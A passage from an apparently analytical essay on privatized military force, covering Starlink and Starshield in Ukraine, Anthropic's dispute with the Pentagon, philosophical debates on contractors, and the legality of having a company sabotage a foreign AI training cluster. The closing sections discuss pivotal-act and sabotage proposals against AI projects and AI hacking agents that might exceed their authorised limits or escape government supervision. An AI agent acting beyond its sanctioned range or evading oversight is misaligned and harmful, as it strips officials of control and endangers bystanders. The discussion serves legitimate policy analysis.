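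Ukraine responded with speed limits and a whitelist. Since February 2, a terminal has worked in Ukraine only if it is on a list that the government compiles and SpaceX enforces. Civilians register their terminals at post offices and administrative centers, while the military has its own channel. Soon afterward, according to the Ukrainian technology magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, the defense ministry said that listed terminals were working and Russian ones were blocked. Khimich writes that this confidence lasted until investigators found that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals.

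This decision divided authority more clearly than any other Starlink decision. Ukraine decided who could use the network on its territory, and SpaceX carried out the decision. Its failures were ordinary, since people can lie when they register a terminal. The arrangement depended on SpaceX agreeing to enforce the list, because Ukraine could not have blocked the Russian terminals through the network on its own.

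### Who slowed Starshield?

On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian units' Starshield receivers stopped working on anything that moved fast. The next day the receivers worked again, but only up to 160 kilometers an hour. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones to shoot down Russia's Shahed attack drones. A Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometers an hour, so an interceptor that loses its connection at 160 will struggle to catch one.

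Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House, in a message telling Pentagon leaders that the service needed to be slowed (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). President Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. A senior official said the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not answer when asked whether someone else there had.

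Musk said that the government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit on it was the military's or the president's decision. He also said that SpaceX itself had closed a "loophole" in ordinary Starlink, because using a civilian service for offensive drone strikes broke its terms of use. The published terms, which Silverman quotes, are broader. Under them, Starlink is not intended for use with "offensive or defensive weaponry", which would rule out the interceptors as well. Ukraine had been guiding drones with Starlink for years. A company that seldom enforces a rule this broad gets more power from being able to start enforcing it at almost any time than from the rule itself.

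Nobody has established who gave the order. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector* (2026). The inspector general declined, calling it a contractual matter, ABC News reported in *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

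On October 24 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that both services were back to the speeds Ukraine needed. Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) reported that the limit had returned along the whole front by November 12. On November 24 Zelensky said it was still in force, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

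Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, wrote to Musk on November 20. Himes (2026) asked whether SpaceX had changed the service on its own or at an official's direction, and said that SpaceX had ignored his staff's requests for a briefing. A senior member of the committee had to ask the contractor this question five weeks later, which shows how little the contract had settled. The Enterprise in Iran-Contra let officials deny a private operation, whereas here the government and the company could each attribute the same act to the other.

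### Microsoft and the satellite pictures

Microsoft also played a large part in the war, but its role caused much less argument. Hours before the invasion, its analysts found new data-destroying software on Ukrainian networks. They warned the government and updated the company's antivirus program within three hours. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let ministries store data abroad, and Microsoft helped move the data out of reach of Russian missiles. The company valued its free help at more than $400 million through 2023. It got an American court order before taking over seven internet domains that Russian military hackers were using against Ukrainian targets.

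Microsoft acted with the consent of the people whose computers it was defending, or with a judge's permission. It also had less leverage than SpaceX, because nobody could replace Starlink at the front. If Microsoft had stopped helping, the government could have turned to Amazon or Google, which also hosted Ukrainian data.

In March 2025 the US government, rather than a company, cut off Ukraine's access to an online library of commercial satellite pictures. The Trump administration had paused intelligence support for Ukraine after Trump and Zelensky quarreled in the Oval Office. Maxar, an American company, took most of the pictures, but the library belonged to a US government program, and the agency in charge confirmed that it had suspended Ukraine's access on the administration's instructions. The United States agreed to resume intelligence sharing on March 11, after Ukraine accepted a proposed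 ceasefire. In the meantime Ukraine could still buy pictures from other companies, but it lost a free and convenient source while Russia was retaking territory in its Kursk region.

Losing the pictures was just as bad for a Ukrainian commander whether a president or a company executive ordered it, but the president could more easily be held accountable. Everyone knew within days which government had made the decision and what it wanted, so Ukraine could negotiate and American voters could object.

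### Refusing a service

Musk's defenders say he only declined to help, as any owner may, while his critics say he used his network to control another country's army. Each description fits some of his decisions.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1969 that whether someone is making a threat or an offer depends on what would otherwise have happened, either in the normal course of events or as morality requires. A shopkeeper who won't sell you a rope has not coerced you, but letting go of a rope he is holding while you climb is different. On this approach, SpaceX was within its rights as an owner to refuse service off Crimea if the corrected account is true, because it had never agreed to provide coverage there. Its fault was failing to tell the Ukrainians where coverage ended. The reported shutdown around Kherson is much closer to coercion, because soldiers had reasonably planned on a service they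 already had. The law treats some other essential services in this way. For example, a doctor may generally decline a new patient but may not walk out during an operation.

Attaching a condition to the service further strengthens the case for calling it coercion. If the White House slowed Starshield to make Ukraine stop bombing refineries, it was using a private network to coerce an ally.

There are good reasons to protect companies' right to refuse military requests. Once Ukraine asked Musk about Crimea, he could not have stayed out of the decision, because saying yes would have involved a private citizen's company in an attack on a nuclear power's fleet. Engineers who enable a particular strike may also become lawful targets. Refusal can restrain governments too. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used to store Palestinians' phone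 calls, which a rule that companies must always serve armies would have forbidden.

Technology firms have the same power outside war. If the foreign AI project in the cluster case rented its chips from an American cloud company, the company could stop the work by closing the project's account, without breaking into anything.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. When talks failed, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

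Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in two courts, with different results. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the label "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but bars it from punishing the company's other business, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a separate, narrower case, reasoning that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to Eastman (2026) in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was weighing its options in late September, Stanciuc (2026)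 reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Anthropic had a better claim to an owner's right than SpaceX did at Kherson, because it stated its limits openly and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor. The appeals court's worry is still reasonable, since a limit that looks clear in a contract may become a dispute during an operation, when the military has no time to change suppliers. That risk gives the Pentagon a reason to buy elsewhere, but it is a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

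### Contracts, compulsion and public ownership

A contract can state who may change a service, for what reasons and with how much notice. The 2023 arrangement evidently didn't do this well enough to prevent the confusion of October 2026. Even a good contract would be of limited use to Ukraine, which can't enforce the Starshield contract because it isn't a party to it, and court-awarded damages would come too late to help a drone crew that needs the service immediately. Congress could apply more pressure through funding. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Himes telling the director of national intelligence that his committee cannot fund "government systems that the government will not fully control". By late November Congress had imposed no restrictions, and cutting off SpaceX would hurt a government that relies heavily on it.

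Governments can go further and compel companies by law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets US presidents require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first. Its definition of national defense includes "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation", so a president could plausibly have used it to order SpaceX to keep Kherson connected. The act would not have helped in October 2026 if the White House wanted the service slowed. It is also poorly suited to settling disputes over principle. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, but it is doubtful that a law about filling orders lets the government make a company build a product it has refused to sell to anyone.

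Public ownership would remove the company's veto, but it matters to Ukraine which country owns the network. The Pentagon has bought some satellites of its own, but relying on them would leave Ukraine as dependent on Washington as it was for satellite images in 2025. Kyiv already needs American permission for some uses of Starlink. Its defense ministry asked for approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. After the October slowdown, the ministry began exploring satellite communications of its own with two Finnish companies, Iceye and Nokia. Matching Starlink would require a great many satellites, though, and the European Union does not expect its own much smaller network to be fully working until about 2030.

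A cheaper protection is a second supplier, even a worse one, because a company loses most of its power over an army that can switch. The American procurement rule on critical functions is based on the same idea. That rule concerns staff, who could not have replaced several thousand satellites, but before an army builds its tactics around any service, it could ask how it would carry on without the supplier.

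## Is it wrong to privatize force even when contractors perform well?

Most complaints about private force concern something that went wrong, such as guards who shot a family in a car or a middleman who overcharged. A government could address these complaints by hiring good companies and watching them closely. Some philosophers think it would still be doing wrong, because a company cannot properly use force for the public however well it performs.

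In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the legal scholar Alexander Volokh (2026) tells critics to imagine a clever supporter of privatization who answers every past failure with a new contract term. An objection applies to privatization itself only if no contract term could meet it. Otherwise, it is an objection to a bad contract.

### What a better contract could fix

By this test, high cost and abuse are problems that can be fixed. A government can ask for bids and keep the work if its own people are cheaper, and it can put armed contractors under military courts. The philosopher Cécile Fabre, who defends hired soldiers in *In Defence of Mercenarism* (2010), also treats weak oversight as fixable. She proposes that when a contractor's employer and the officer in charge give conflicting orders, the officer's order should always prevail, and that no employer should be able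 to hold a contractor to a duty that breaks the law of war.

Contractors may also make wars easier to start, because voters pay less attention when the dead are not soldiers. A legislature could respond by requiring the government to publicly report contractors' deaths and by voting on how many contractors it may hire. Fabre accepts that there would be good reason to outlaw private fighters if they increased violence overall. She adds that governments that send their own armies into unjust wars should face equally harsh sanctions.

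The oldest complaint about mercenaries is that they fight for money. Fabre points out that many young people join regular armies to escape poverty, while many contractors are former soldiers who believe they are still serving their country. Even a greedy contractor may do the job well, just as a surgeon who cares only about the fee may operate well. Greed matters if it leads to worse conduct, and the evidence comparing contractors with soldiers doesn't settle whether it does. Volokh criticizes the Israeli Supreme Court on similar grounds for treating a prison company's profit motive as decisive. He notes that former prison officials who care about the work might run such a company, and that some public guards care only about their pay.

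The philosopher James Pattison (2014) examines a related worry about self-sacrifice. Soldiers agree that their superiors may send them to die, but contractors do not, so an army that relies on contractors may lose them when it needs them most. A statute could forbid contractors to quit during a battle, but that would make them more like soldiers.

An objection that a better contract could fix can still be a good reason to vote against the contract on offer. Volokh concedes that nobody should support a bad proposal just because a better one is imaginable. Some harms also build up across many contracts. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner's warning that privatization can gradually move a political system from democratic oversight to oversight by the rich. This could happen even if each company did its job better than the government had,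 so improving one contract at a time would not solve the problem.

### A roadblock and a massacre

Two imaginary cases help clarify the remaining objections. In one, a soldier and a contractor guard the same roadblock for a country fighting a just war of self-defense. A truck full of explosives speeds toward a hospital. An officer orders both to shoot the driver, and both do. They have the same training, hurt nobody else, and would face the same court if they committed a crime.

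In the other case, a militia is massacring the people of a town, and no government will send troops. A donor-funded private company with 300 fighters could stop the killing, but no state has hired or authorized it.

At the roadblock, the only difference between the two shooters is who employs them, because the officer has decided for both whether to use force. In the town, a private company also makes that decision. Feldman (2011), in *War and Privatization*, similarly distinguishes authorizing a war from supplying the people who fight it, and argues that private parties may not authorize a war because of the risks they would impose on others. Complaints about cost, abuse and greed concern how well people do the job and why they do it, rather than who acts or who decides, and a public army can fail in the same ways.

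### Can a company act in the public's name?

According to the legal scholars Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, a private party can do what the state ordered without carrying out the state's order. On their view, the contractor at the roadblock fires when the officer says so, but his shot is not an act of the state. Their argument, which they developed further in *Inherently Public Goods* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024), has four main steps:

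1. Some uses of force achieve their purpose only as acts of the political community. Punishment condemns a wrong, and the condemnation has to come from the community. A war for the public good must be the public's own act.
2. An act belongs to the community only if the person who performs it defers to the community's judgment. Someone who relies on his own judgment acts for himself, even if he does the job well.
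3. An order cannot contain all of that judgment, because it leaves gaps. Officials fill them by drawing on a practice that they have developed together and that politicians can step in and change.
4. Contractors stand outside that practice. Within the terms of their contract, they have a right to make their own choices.

This objection is about who uses force, so better performance by contractors would not answer it. In *Outsourcing Violence?*, Harel notes that most theorists already hold that only the state may decide to start a war or punish someone. He argues that the power to carry out such decisions also belongs to the state.

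The argument is more convincing for punishment than for war. If a stranger locks a burglar in a cellar for as long as a court would have imprisoned him, the burglar has suffered, but the community has not condemned him. This reasoning assumes that punishment is a way to express condemnation. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli objects that the argument is irrelevant to people who think punishment exists to reform criminals or to give them what they deserve.

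The patients in the hospital need someone to stop the truck, and a contractor's bullet protects them as well as a soldier's. The order also specifies the target and the moment, so it leaves hardly anything for a shared practice to decide. A government could concede that contractors cannot "wage war" in Dorfman and Harel's sense and still hire them, since their work saves the same lives. International law would treat the contractor's shot as the state's act because an officer ordered it. Dorfman and Harel are concerned with moral rather than legal attribution, but they would still need to explain why citizens could regard a shot ordered by their own state's officer as somebody else's act.

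Dorfman and Harel have a better argument against a contractor who patrols a district for six months. He has to decide whom to search, whom to trust and how much risk to accept to spare a bystander. It matters a good deal whether he learned the standards for these decisions from the army or his employer.

Their argument does not apply to the private rescue of the town, because it covers only wars that serve a state's own legitimate interests, such as self-defense. As Volokh notes, they exclude wars whose purposes don't depend on any state, and their main example is humanitarian intervention. They say anyone may fight such a war, "regardless of the identity of the agent". They therefore find fault with a contractor who protects a hospital under a national army's orders, but not with a company that goes to war on its own initiative to save strangers, which is the opposite of what many critics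 of private force would expect.

### Living under a company's decisions

Cordelli, in *The Privatized State*, starts with the people subject to power. She agrees with Immanuel Kant that people are free only if their ability to choose and pursue their own ends does not depend on someone else's one-sided will. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Anyone who decides alone what other people's rights and duties are subjects them to his will, even if his decisions are sensible. Cordelli thinks democratic lawmaking can avoid this because, under the right conditions, it expresses a will that citizens share.

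But the people who carry out a law must make further decisions. Cordelli, in *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, gives the example of prison officers, who act partly as judges. She argues that such people must also act in the public's name. They need valid authority, must stay within it as the public understands it, and must act for reasons that suit a public role. The rules and training of a public office are meant to keep private purposes out, whereas a company is entitled to its own purposes.

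Cordelli's main example, which Volokh describes, is a welfare contractor called WorkOpts. It contracted to serve 1,200 welfare recipients a year and find jobs for at least 10 percent of them, while its parent company required an 8 percent profit. WorkOpts met the terms of its contract but drastically cut the time its caseworkers spent with each person. In her view, its managers were not acting in the government's name, because the need for profit shaped how they understood their duties. An armed company hired to keep a road open could similarly save on guards by turning back every driver who looked suspicious, without breaking its contract.

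She also argues that a democratic people may not give away its ability to govern itself. A government that contracts out more and more work loses the employees who know how to do it, and then has trouble checking the companies' work. A single contract may be harmless, but past some threshold each new one becomes wrong. Volokh replies that you can judge a painter's work without being able to paint a house. That works for a finished wall, but a night patrol is much harder to judge when the only record is the company's own report.

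Cordelli is mainly concerned with who makes decisions, but she recognizes that the people carrying out a policy make many of them. The contractor at the roadblock decides very little, so her argument gives little reason to object to that one shot. It would give more reason if the contractor chose which cars to stop, or if the army could no longer guard the road itself.

The company that rescues the town has no authority from the people there. Stopping the killers need not impose a new duty on them, since they already had a duty not to kill. But the company must also decide how many bystanders to endanger, and perhaps later whom to detain and who may return home. On Cordelli's reasoning, its position gets worse the longer it stays and the more it governs. Her later article, *The wrong of mercenarism* (Cordelli, 2023), makes a separate objection based on the promise a hired fighter gives, with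 exceptions for weak or failing states and for low-risk tasks.

Public officials impose their own judgments too. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, contends that policymaking by officials has much the same legitimacy problem that she finds in privatization. Volokh adds that real democracies fall so far short of her ideal that the practical choice may be between two flawed arrangements. Cordelli accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees. That is a sensible answer, but it means she can't rule out that a closely supervised company is more legitimate than a corrupt ministry.

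### Whose war is it?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that citizens of a democracy share responsibility for the wars it fights, and that those more able to influence a war bear more responsibility. In a 2008 essay on Blackwater in *The New Republic*, he acknowledged that states often use force irresponsibly but argued that they are still the only reliable means people have of holding anyone publicly responsible for its use.

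Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, extend a similar concern to public services in general. They argue that privatization cuts the link between citizens and the decisions made for them, which weakens their sense of shared responsibility. As Cordelli recounts, the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau similarly feared that citizens who paid others to fight would come to care more about comfort than freedom.

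If the problem with privatization is that voters stop paying attention, it can be at least partly fixed. Volokh imagines private prisons so controversial that legislators constantly question the companies' chief executives and the public watches the prisons more closely than before. A small professional army can also let most citizens ignore a war, so the view that citizens should bear the burdens of their wars in person is as much an argument for conscription as against contractors.

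The citizens are equally responsible for both shots at the roadblock, because their officer ordered both. Walzer's argument is therefore about who decides to use force and who can be held accountable for it, more than who fires. It applies more strongly to the rescue company, which no voters can recall if it takes sides in the conflict or refuses to leave. Walzer has long defended armed intervention against massacres, even by a single state acting without the United Nations. His argument gives the company a reason to seek a government willing to take responsibility for the operation, but it would be hard to justify letting the townspeople die during the search.

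### If the war is just, does the contract matter?

Fabre compares three people who know that they will be paid to kill. Blue joins the national army, White works for a military company, and Red is a freelance mercenary. If Blue may choose this work, it seems that White and Red may too. But Fabre thinks freedom to choose an occupation cannot justify the whole arrangement, because a state has no career to pursue, so this freedom doesn't explain its right to hire them.

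She bases that right on the needs of the people the state is defending. A state fighting a just war may buy guns from a private manufacturer and pay a standing army. Fabre concludes that it may also pay private soldiers, because they too provide what it needs to protect people from an unjust attack. White and Red may not fight in an unjust war, and neither may Blue. This contradicts a traditional rule that soldiers on either side may kill enemy soldiers, whichever side started the war unjustly.

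For Fabre, then, the justice of the killing depends on the cause and how people fight, not on who employs them. This seems right at the roadblock. The step from buying guns to hiring soldiers is harder to accept in longer operations, because a contractor, unlike a gun, sometimes chooses the target. Fabre treats the loss of control as a problem to solve with licensing, prosecution and international regulation. She also says she is not defending how the United States used contractors in Iraq.

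Some governments cannot rely on their own armies, and Fabre argues that hiring outsiders may give them more control over violence. She calls it "a piece of fetishism" to deny a state the means of defending itself just because those means are private. One of her examples is Sierra Leone, which brought in the company Executive Outcomes during its civil war in the 1990s. The company drove the rebels back, but it left in early 1997, a coup overthrew the government that May, and the war lasted until 2002. The common view Fabre cites, that Sierra Leone could end the war only after it hired the company, therefore overstates the company's role. The case does show that a private force can help a government survive, and that the government may be vulnerable once the force leaves.

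Her article covers only forces that states hire, so it doesn't directly address the private rescue. Much of her reasoning still applies, since she holds that people under unjust attack may ask others for help and that others may give it. But a private rescue lacks someone to judge whether its cause is just. A company that wrongly believed it was preventing a massacre would feel just as entitled to attack as one that was right. Governments make such mistakes too, but they usually have to persuade more people before acting.

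Fabre and her opponents disagree less than it first appears. She leaves open the possibility that punishing people differs from killing to defend others, in which case a state could hire private soldiers but not private jailers. Dorfman and Harel's argument is most convincing about punishment, and Fabre's about defense.

### Real objections that other reasons can outweigh

Pattison, in *The Morality of Private War*, takes a position between Fabre and the critics. He thinks some problems with private force come from poor regulation, while others are more fundamental, so states should prefer public forces. But he thinks using private companies may be justified in rare cases. The lives at stake may outweigh even an objection that no contract could fix.

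He would therefore have a reason to staff the roadblock with two soldiers if the army had them, but that is no reason for the contractor to hold his fire. In the town, the number of lives at risk could outweigh even a serious objection to private force. The objection would still be a reason to hand over to a public force as soon as one was willing to come.

Pattison observes in Our World's *The Hazards of Going to War for Profit* that major Western states can no longer wage war without relying to some extent on private contractors. An immediate ban would therefore obstruct just wars along with unjust ones. Rebuilding public forces first would be more reasonable, but that takes years. Pattison's approach allows for such tradeoffs, but people who accept all his objections could still disagree about whether to sign the next contract.

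### When does a contractor become an official?

Dorfman and Harel define officials by how they work, not by who employs them. They admit that a private company's employees could count as public officials if they joined the shared practice and deferred to the government in everything. They call this "fantastic", because the company would have to give up its own purposes. Volokh answers that companies agree to many kinds of conditions if they are paid enough, and that making money by obeying the government is a good private purpose.

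Volokh imagines a company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat that trains civil servants cheaply, keeps them on its own payroll and sends them to government agencies. They wear the agency's uniform, follow its orders and have the usual job protections. The company makes a profit and never interferes. Volokh thinks this arrangement satisfies Cordelli as well as Dorfman and Harel, and concludes that they don't really oppose privatization in the usual sense of the word. If they reply that Rent-a-Bureaucrat has become public, he thinks they are changing their criteria after the company has met them.

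The military equivalent would be a company that only recruits and pays people, who would swear an oath, obey only officers, face courts-martial and have no right to quit during a battle. Dorfman and Harel, and Cordelli, would seem to have nothing left to object to. Whether to call these people contractors or soldiers is mostly a dispute about words, and the critics can fairly say that Volokh has accepted all their conditions.

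A more substantial disagreement is over how much control a contract can give the government. Dorfman and Harel say a contractor has a right against the government that an official lacks. Volokh replies that the government can write a contract it may end at any time, or can break the contract and pay damages. That may be enough for a prison, but a commander whose contractors refuse to advance cannot wait for the government to hire another company. He needs people with a legal duty to obey him, and imposing that duty on contractors makes them very much like soldiers.

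Britain already does this for some support work. Under its Reserve Forces Act of 1996, certain contractors' employees join the military reserves. When the government calls them up, they do their usual jobs in uniform and under military law. They have driven tank transporters and helped fly refueling aircraft, but Britain has not used the arrangement to hire infantry.

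## Could a company rightly be given the task of disabling another country's AI projects?

A government can't delegate a right it lacks, so the first question is whether the United States could lawfully wreck a foreign AI training cluster with its own personnel. Philosophers who argue about hired soldiers mostly assume that the state may use the force in question and ask only whether it may pay someone else to apply it, but that assumption is doubtful for the cluster.

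### Who has proposed such attacks

The idea of a private team stopping everyone else's AI projects comes from people who fear that advanced AI could kill us all. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, must make it safe on the "first critical try". A team that succeeded would still be in danger because the next team might fail. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that the successful team might therefore want its AI to prevent anyone from building another AGI. Yudkowsky called such a step a "pivotal act". His best-known example was destroying all the world's AI chips, though he said he offered it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

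Wrecking one cluster might gain only a few months, since its owner could rebuild it or rent chips elsewhere. In an online exchange that began with a more drastic idea, "Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth", one participant doubted that the world would be better off after the ten-year delay this might bring. The reply was that ten years would matter enormously to someone who otherwise expected disaster within two. Those planning to attack a single cluster would need either a good use for the few months gained or a willingness to keep attacking.

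Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole approach in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), calling the arguments for it flawed and saying that the plan harms the institutions that adopt it. A laboratory that expects a competitor to disable it has reason to hurry and to hide its work. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested spreading the change across many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

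In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave the task of disabling rival AI projects to states. They described a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on nuclear deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project with covert cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They thought sabotage was easy enough that the leading AI powers were already in this standoff.

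*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies a weakness in the proposal. The standoff is stable only if countries can see each other's progress and reach each other's machines. Security at the main projects would have to keep out criminals and terrorists but let in foreign governments. That is more plausible while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but this requirement could change. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens a state that launches its weapons, while this proposal threatens a state for building AI, so a false alarm about a foreign project would lead to an attack.

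Neither proposal involves hiring a company, but AI companies may now have the best tools for disabling another country's projects. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, leading firms' models have completed simulated attacks on corporate networks. A guarded cluster would be harder to break into than a test network, but a government that wanted to attack such a cluster might well need a company's help.

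### Would the attack be lawful for a state?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Lawyers usually decide whether a computer attack counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of an ordinary weapon. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that the department's lawyers ask whether the physical damage would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it.

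The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a program that wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, records agreement among its experts that Stuxnet was a use of force, but disagreement on whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. Wrecking an AI cluster's cooling equipment would very probably be a use of force too.

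Deleting the half-trained model would probably not count as force under Ney's test, because it would break nothing physical, even if the model had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some states, including France, don't rule out that an attack without physical effects could count as force. Deletion might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other may decide freely, such as its economic system. The attack would look like coercion if its purpose was to make a government give up its national AI program. The case is less clear if a private laboratory owned the model and its government had no policy about it. Ney acknowledged that states disagree about how far this rule extends, and advised military lawyers to "tread carefully".

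That leaves interference that is neither forceful nor coercive, such as briefly locking engineers out of their machines. In Ney's view, international law doesn't generally prohibit such operations on another state's territory. Other governments, including France, consider them violations of sovereignty. So the United States could defend a brief disruption under its own reading of the law, but the attack the planners want needs a legal exception.

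A government that gave a company this task would probably claim self-defense first. A state may respond to an armed attack that is under way or imminent, and the traditional standard for "imminent" is strict. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that private sympathizers were using to supply rebels in Canada. Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously.

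The American and British governments now read imminence more loosely, and consider whether waiting would deprive a state of its last good chance to defend itself. Even on that reading, someone must be preparing an armed attack. A training run that may produce a useful weapon in two years falls well short of that. One whose developers may lose control of their AI is a hazard, like a badly run chemical plant near a border, and not an attack.

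Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. They may not involve force and must be reversible as far as possible. They are also allowed only if the other state has already broken international law, and training an AI model doesn't do that. If the foreign government had stolen an American company's models, Washington might point to the theft. But the United States has long held that international law doesn't prohibit espionage as such, a position Ney repeated, so it would be awkward to call the theft a breach.

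The plea of necessity fits the fear of an AI accident best, because it doesn't require an attack or any other wrongful act. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground in international waters, and nobody protested when Britain bombed it to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state may plead necessity only if nothing else would protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and only if its act doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of another state.

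The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in 1997, after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia over concerns about environmental damage. The court said a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain enough to happen. Hungary lost because the dangers it feared were too uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. An American government would face the same difficulty, since AI researchers disagree deeply about how likely a catastrophe is.

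A state also can't plead necessity if it helped create the danger, and American companies are racing to build the same technology. Nor can necessity excuse a breach of the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression, and most lawyers think it can't justify any use of force. At best, it might excuse deleting a model in a desperate case. As things stand, the United States has no right to wreck the cooling equipment, and it wouldn't gain that right by hiring a company.

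### Which parts of the job could a company do?

If the foreign state were preparing an armed attack, or the Security Council had authorized the operation, American law would matter for deciding who could do the work. The answer would depend on whether the work was building the tools, advising, attacking or choosing the target.

Building the tools is the easiest part to contract out. Like a missile manufacturer, a company that sells the government an exploit makes no decisions on the government's behalf.

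Contractors may lawfully give advice too, but their advice is more dangerous here than in most military contracts. To judge whether a foreign training run is a threat, officials need to know what the finished model could do. The people best able to tell them work for a handful of companies, all of which compete with the target. Those companies might sincerely believe that a competitor's project was reckless and still be wrong in a way that served their own interests. If officials can't question that assessment, the companies are in effect making the decision. The government would need its own experts, or at least advisers with nothing to gain from the attack.

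Carrying out the attack, by contrast, fits the statutory definition of an inherently governmental function and fails the sovereign powers test, however closely an official supervises the contractor. The Pentagon's Instruction 1100.22 goes further and reserves such attacks for military personnel.

The military has the best claim to legal authority for destroying things abroad, but its own rules bar contractors from carrying out the destruction. The departments that now have a program for hiring hackers lack the military's legal authority. An intelligence agency might avoid both problems if the president signed a covert action finding, but the general ban on contracting out inherently governmental work would still apply.

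Even if the Pentagon waived its instruction, its contractors might still violate the federal hacking statute. The statute's exception protects law enforcement and intelligence agencies but doesn't mention the armed forces. Ney argued that the statute doesn't restrict authorized military operations anyway, because courts don't read general laws as binding the government unless Congress makes that clear. A company isn't the government, so it would have to persuade a court that it shares this protection.

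Choosing the target is the decision that most clearly belongs to officials. It requires judging how much danger justifies attacking a foreign country, and the discretion test is meant to keep such value judgments in public hands. It also requires secret information. For example, American spies may already be inside the cluster, and an attack could end their access.

### When AI agents do the hacking

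A company would probably use AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long series of steps by themselves. An agent can try hundreds of ways into a network in the time an official takes to read one page. Nobody could approve every step, so officials would have to approve limits instead: which machines the agent may enter, what it may change there and when it must stop.

That can be enough under the discretion test, which lets contractors make choices within a range the government has set, as long as oversight is meaningful. But this works only if the agent stays within that range. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the company could also face considerable legal liability if an agent escapes government supervision. The August 2026 memorandum relies on the company to stop when it discovers an operation has gone too far, but a fast agent may have done all the damage by then.

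In the cluster case, however, officials have more time than this suggests, because training a large model takes weeks or months. The agents could find a way in, learn which computers control the cooling and then wait for a person to order the damage. Waiting a day for that decision would usually make little difference. The government could monitor the agents with its own system rather than rely on the company's account of what they were doing, and it could keep the ability to cut them off.

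Such a pause has weaknesses. The defenders may discover the agents and shut them out, which puts pressure on officials to decide quickly. Exploring an unfamiliar control system can itself break something. The official who gives the final order also relies mostly on what the agents have reported. If the agents don't notice that the cooling plant also serves a hospital's servers, requiring the official's approval won't protect the hospital.

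AI agents also make it harder to say who is carrying out the attack. The Pentagon could comply with the wording of its instruction by having a lieutenant launch an agent that a company built, because the lieutenant would operate the weapon and the company would only have supplied it. But if the agent chose the route, the machines to disable and the moment to do it, most of the decisions would depend on how the company had trained it. The rule for bomber crews depends on a weapon doing roughly what its operator expects. The military would have to test whether an agent does so before treating the company as an ordinary supplier.

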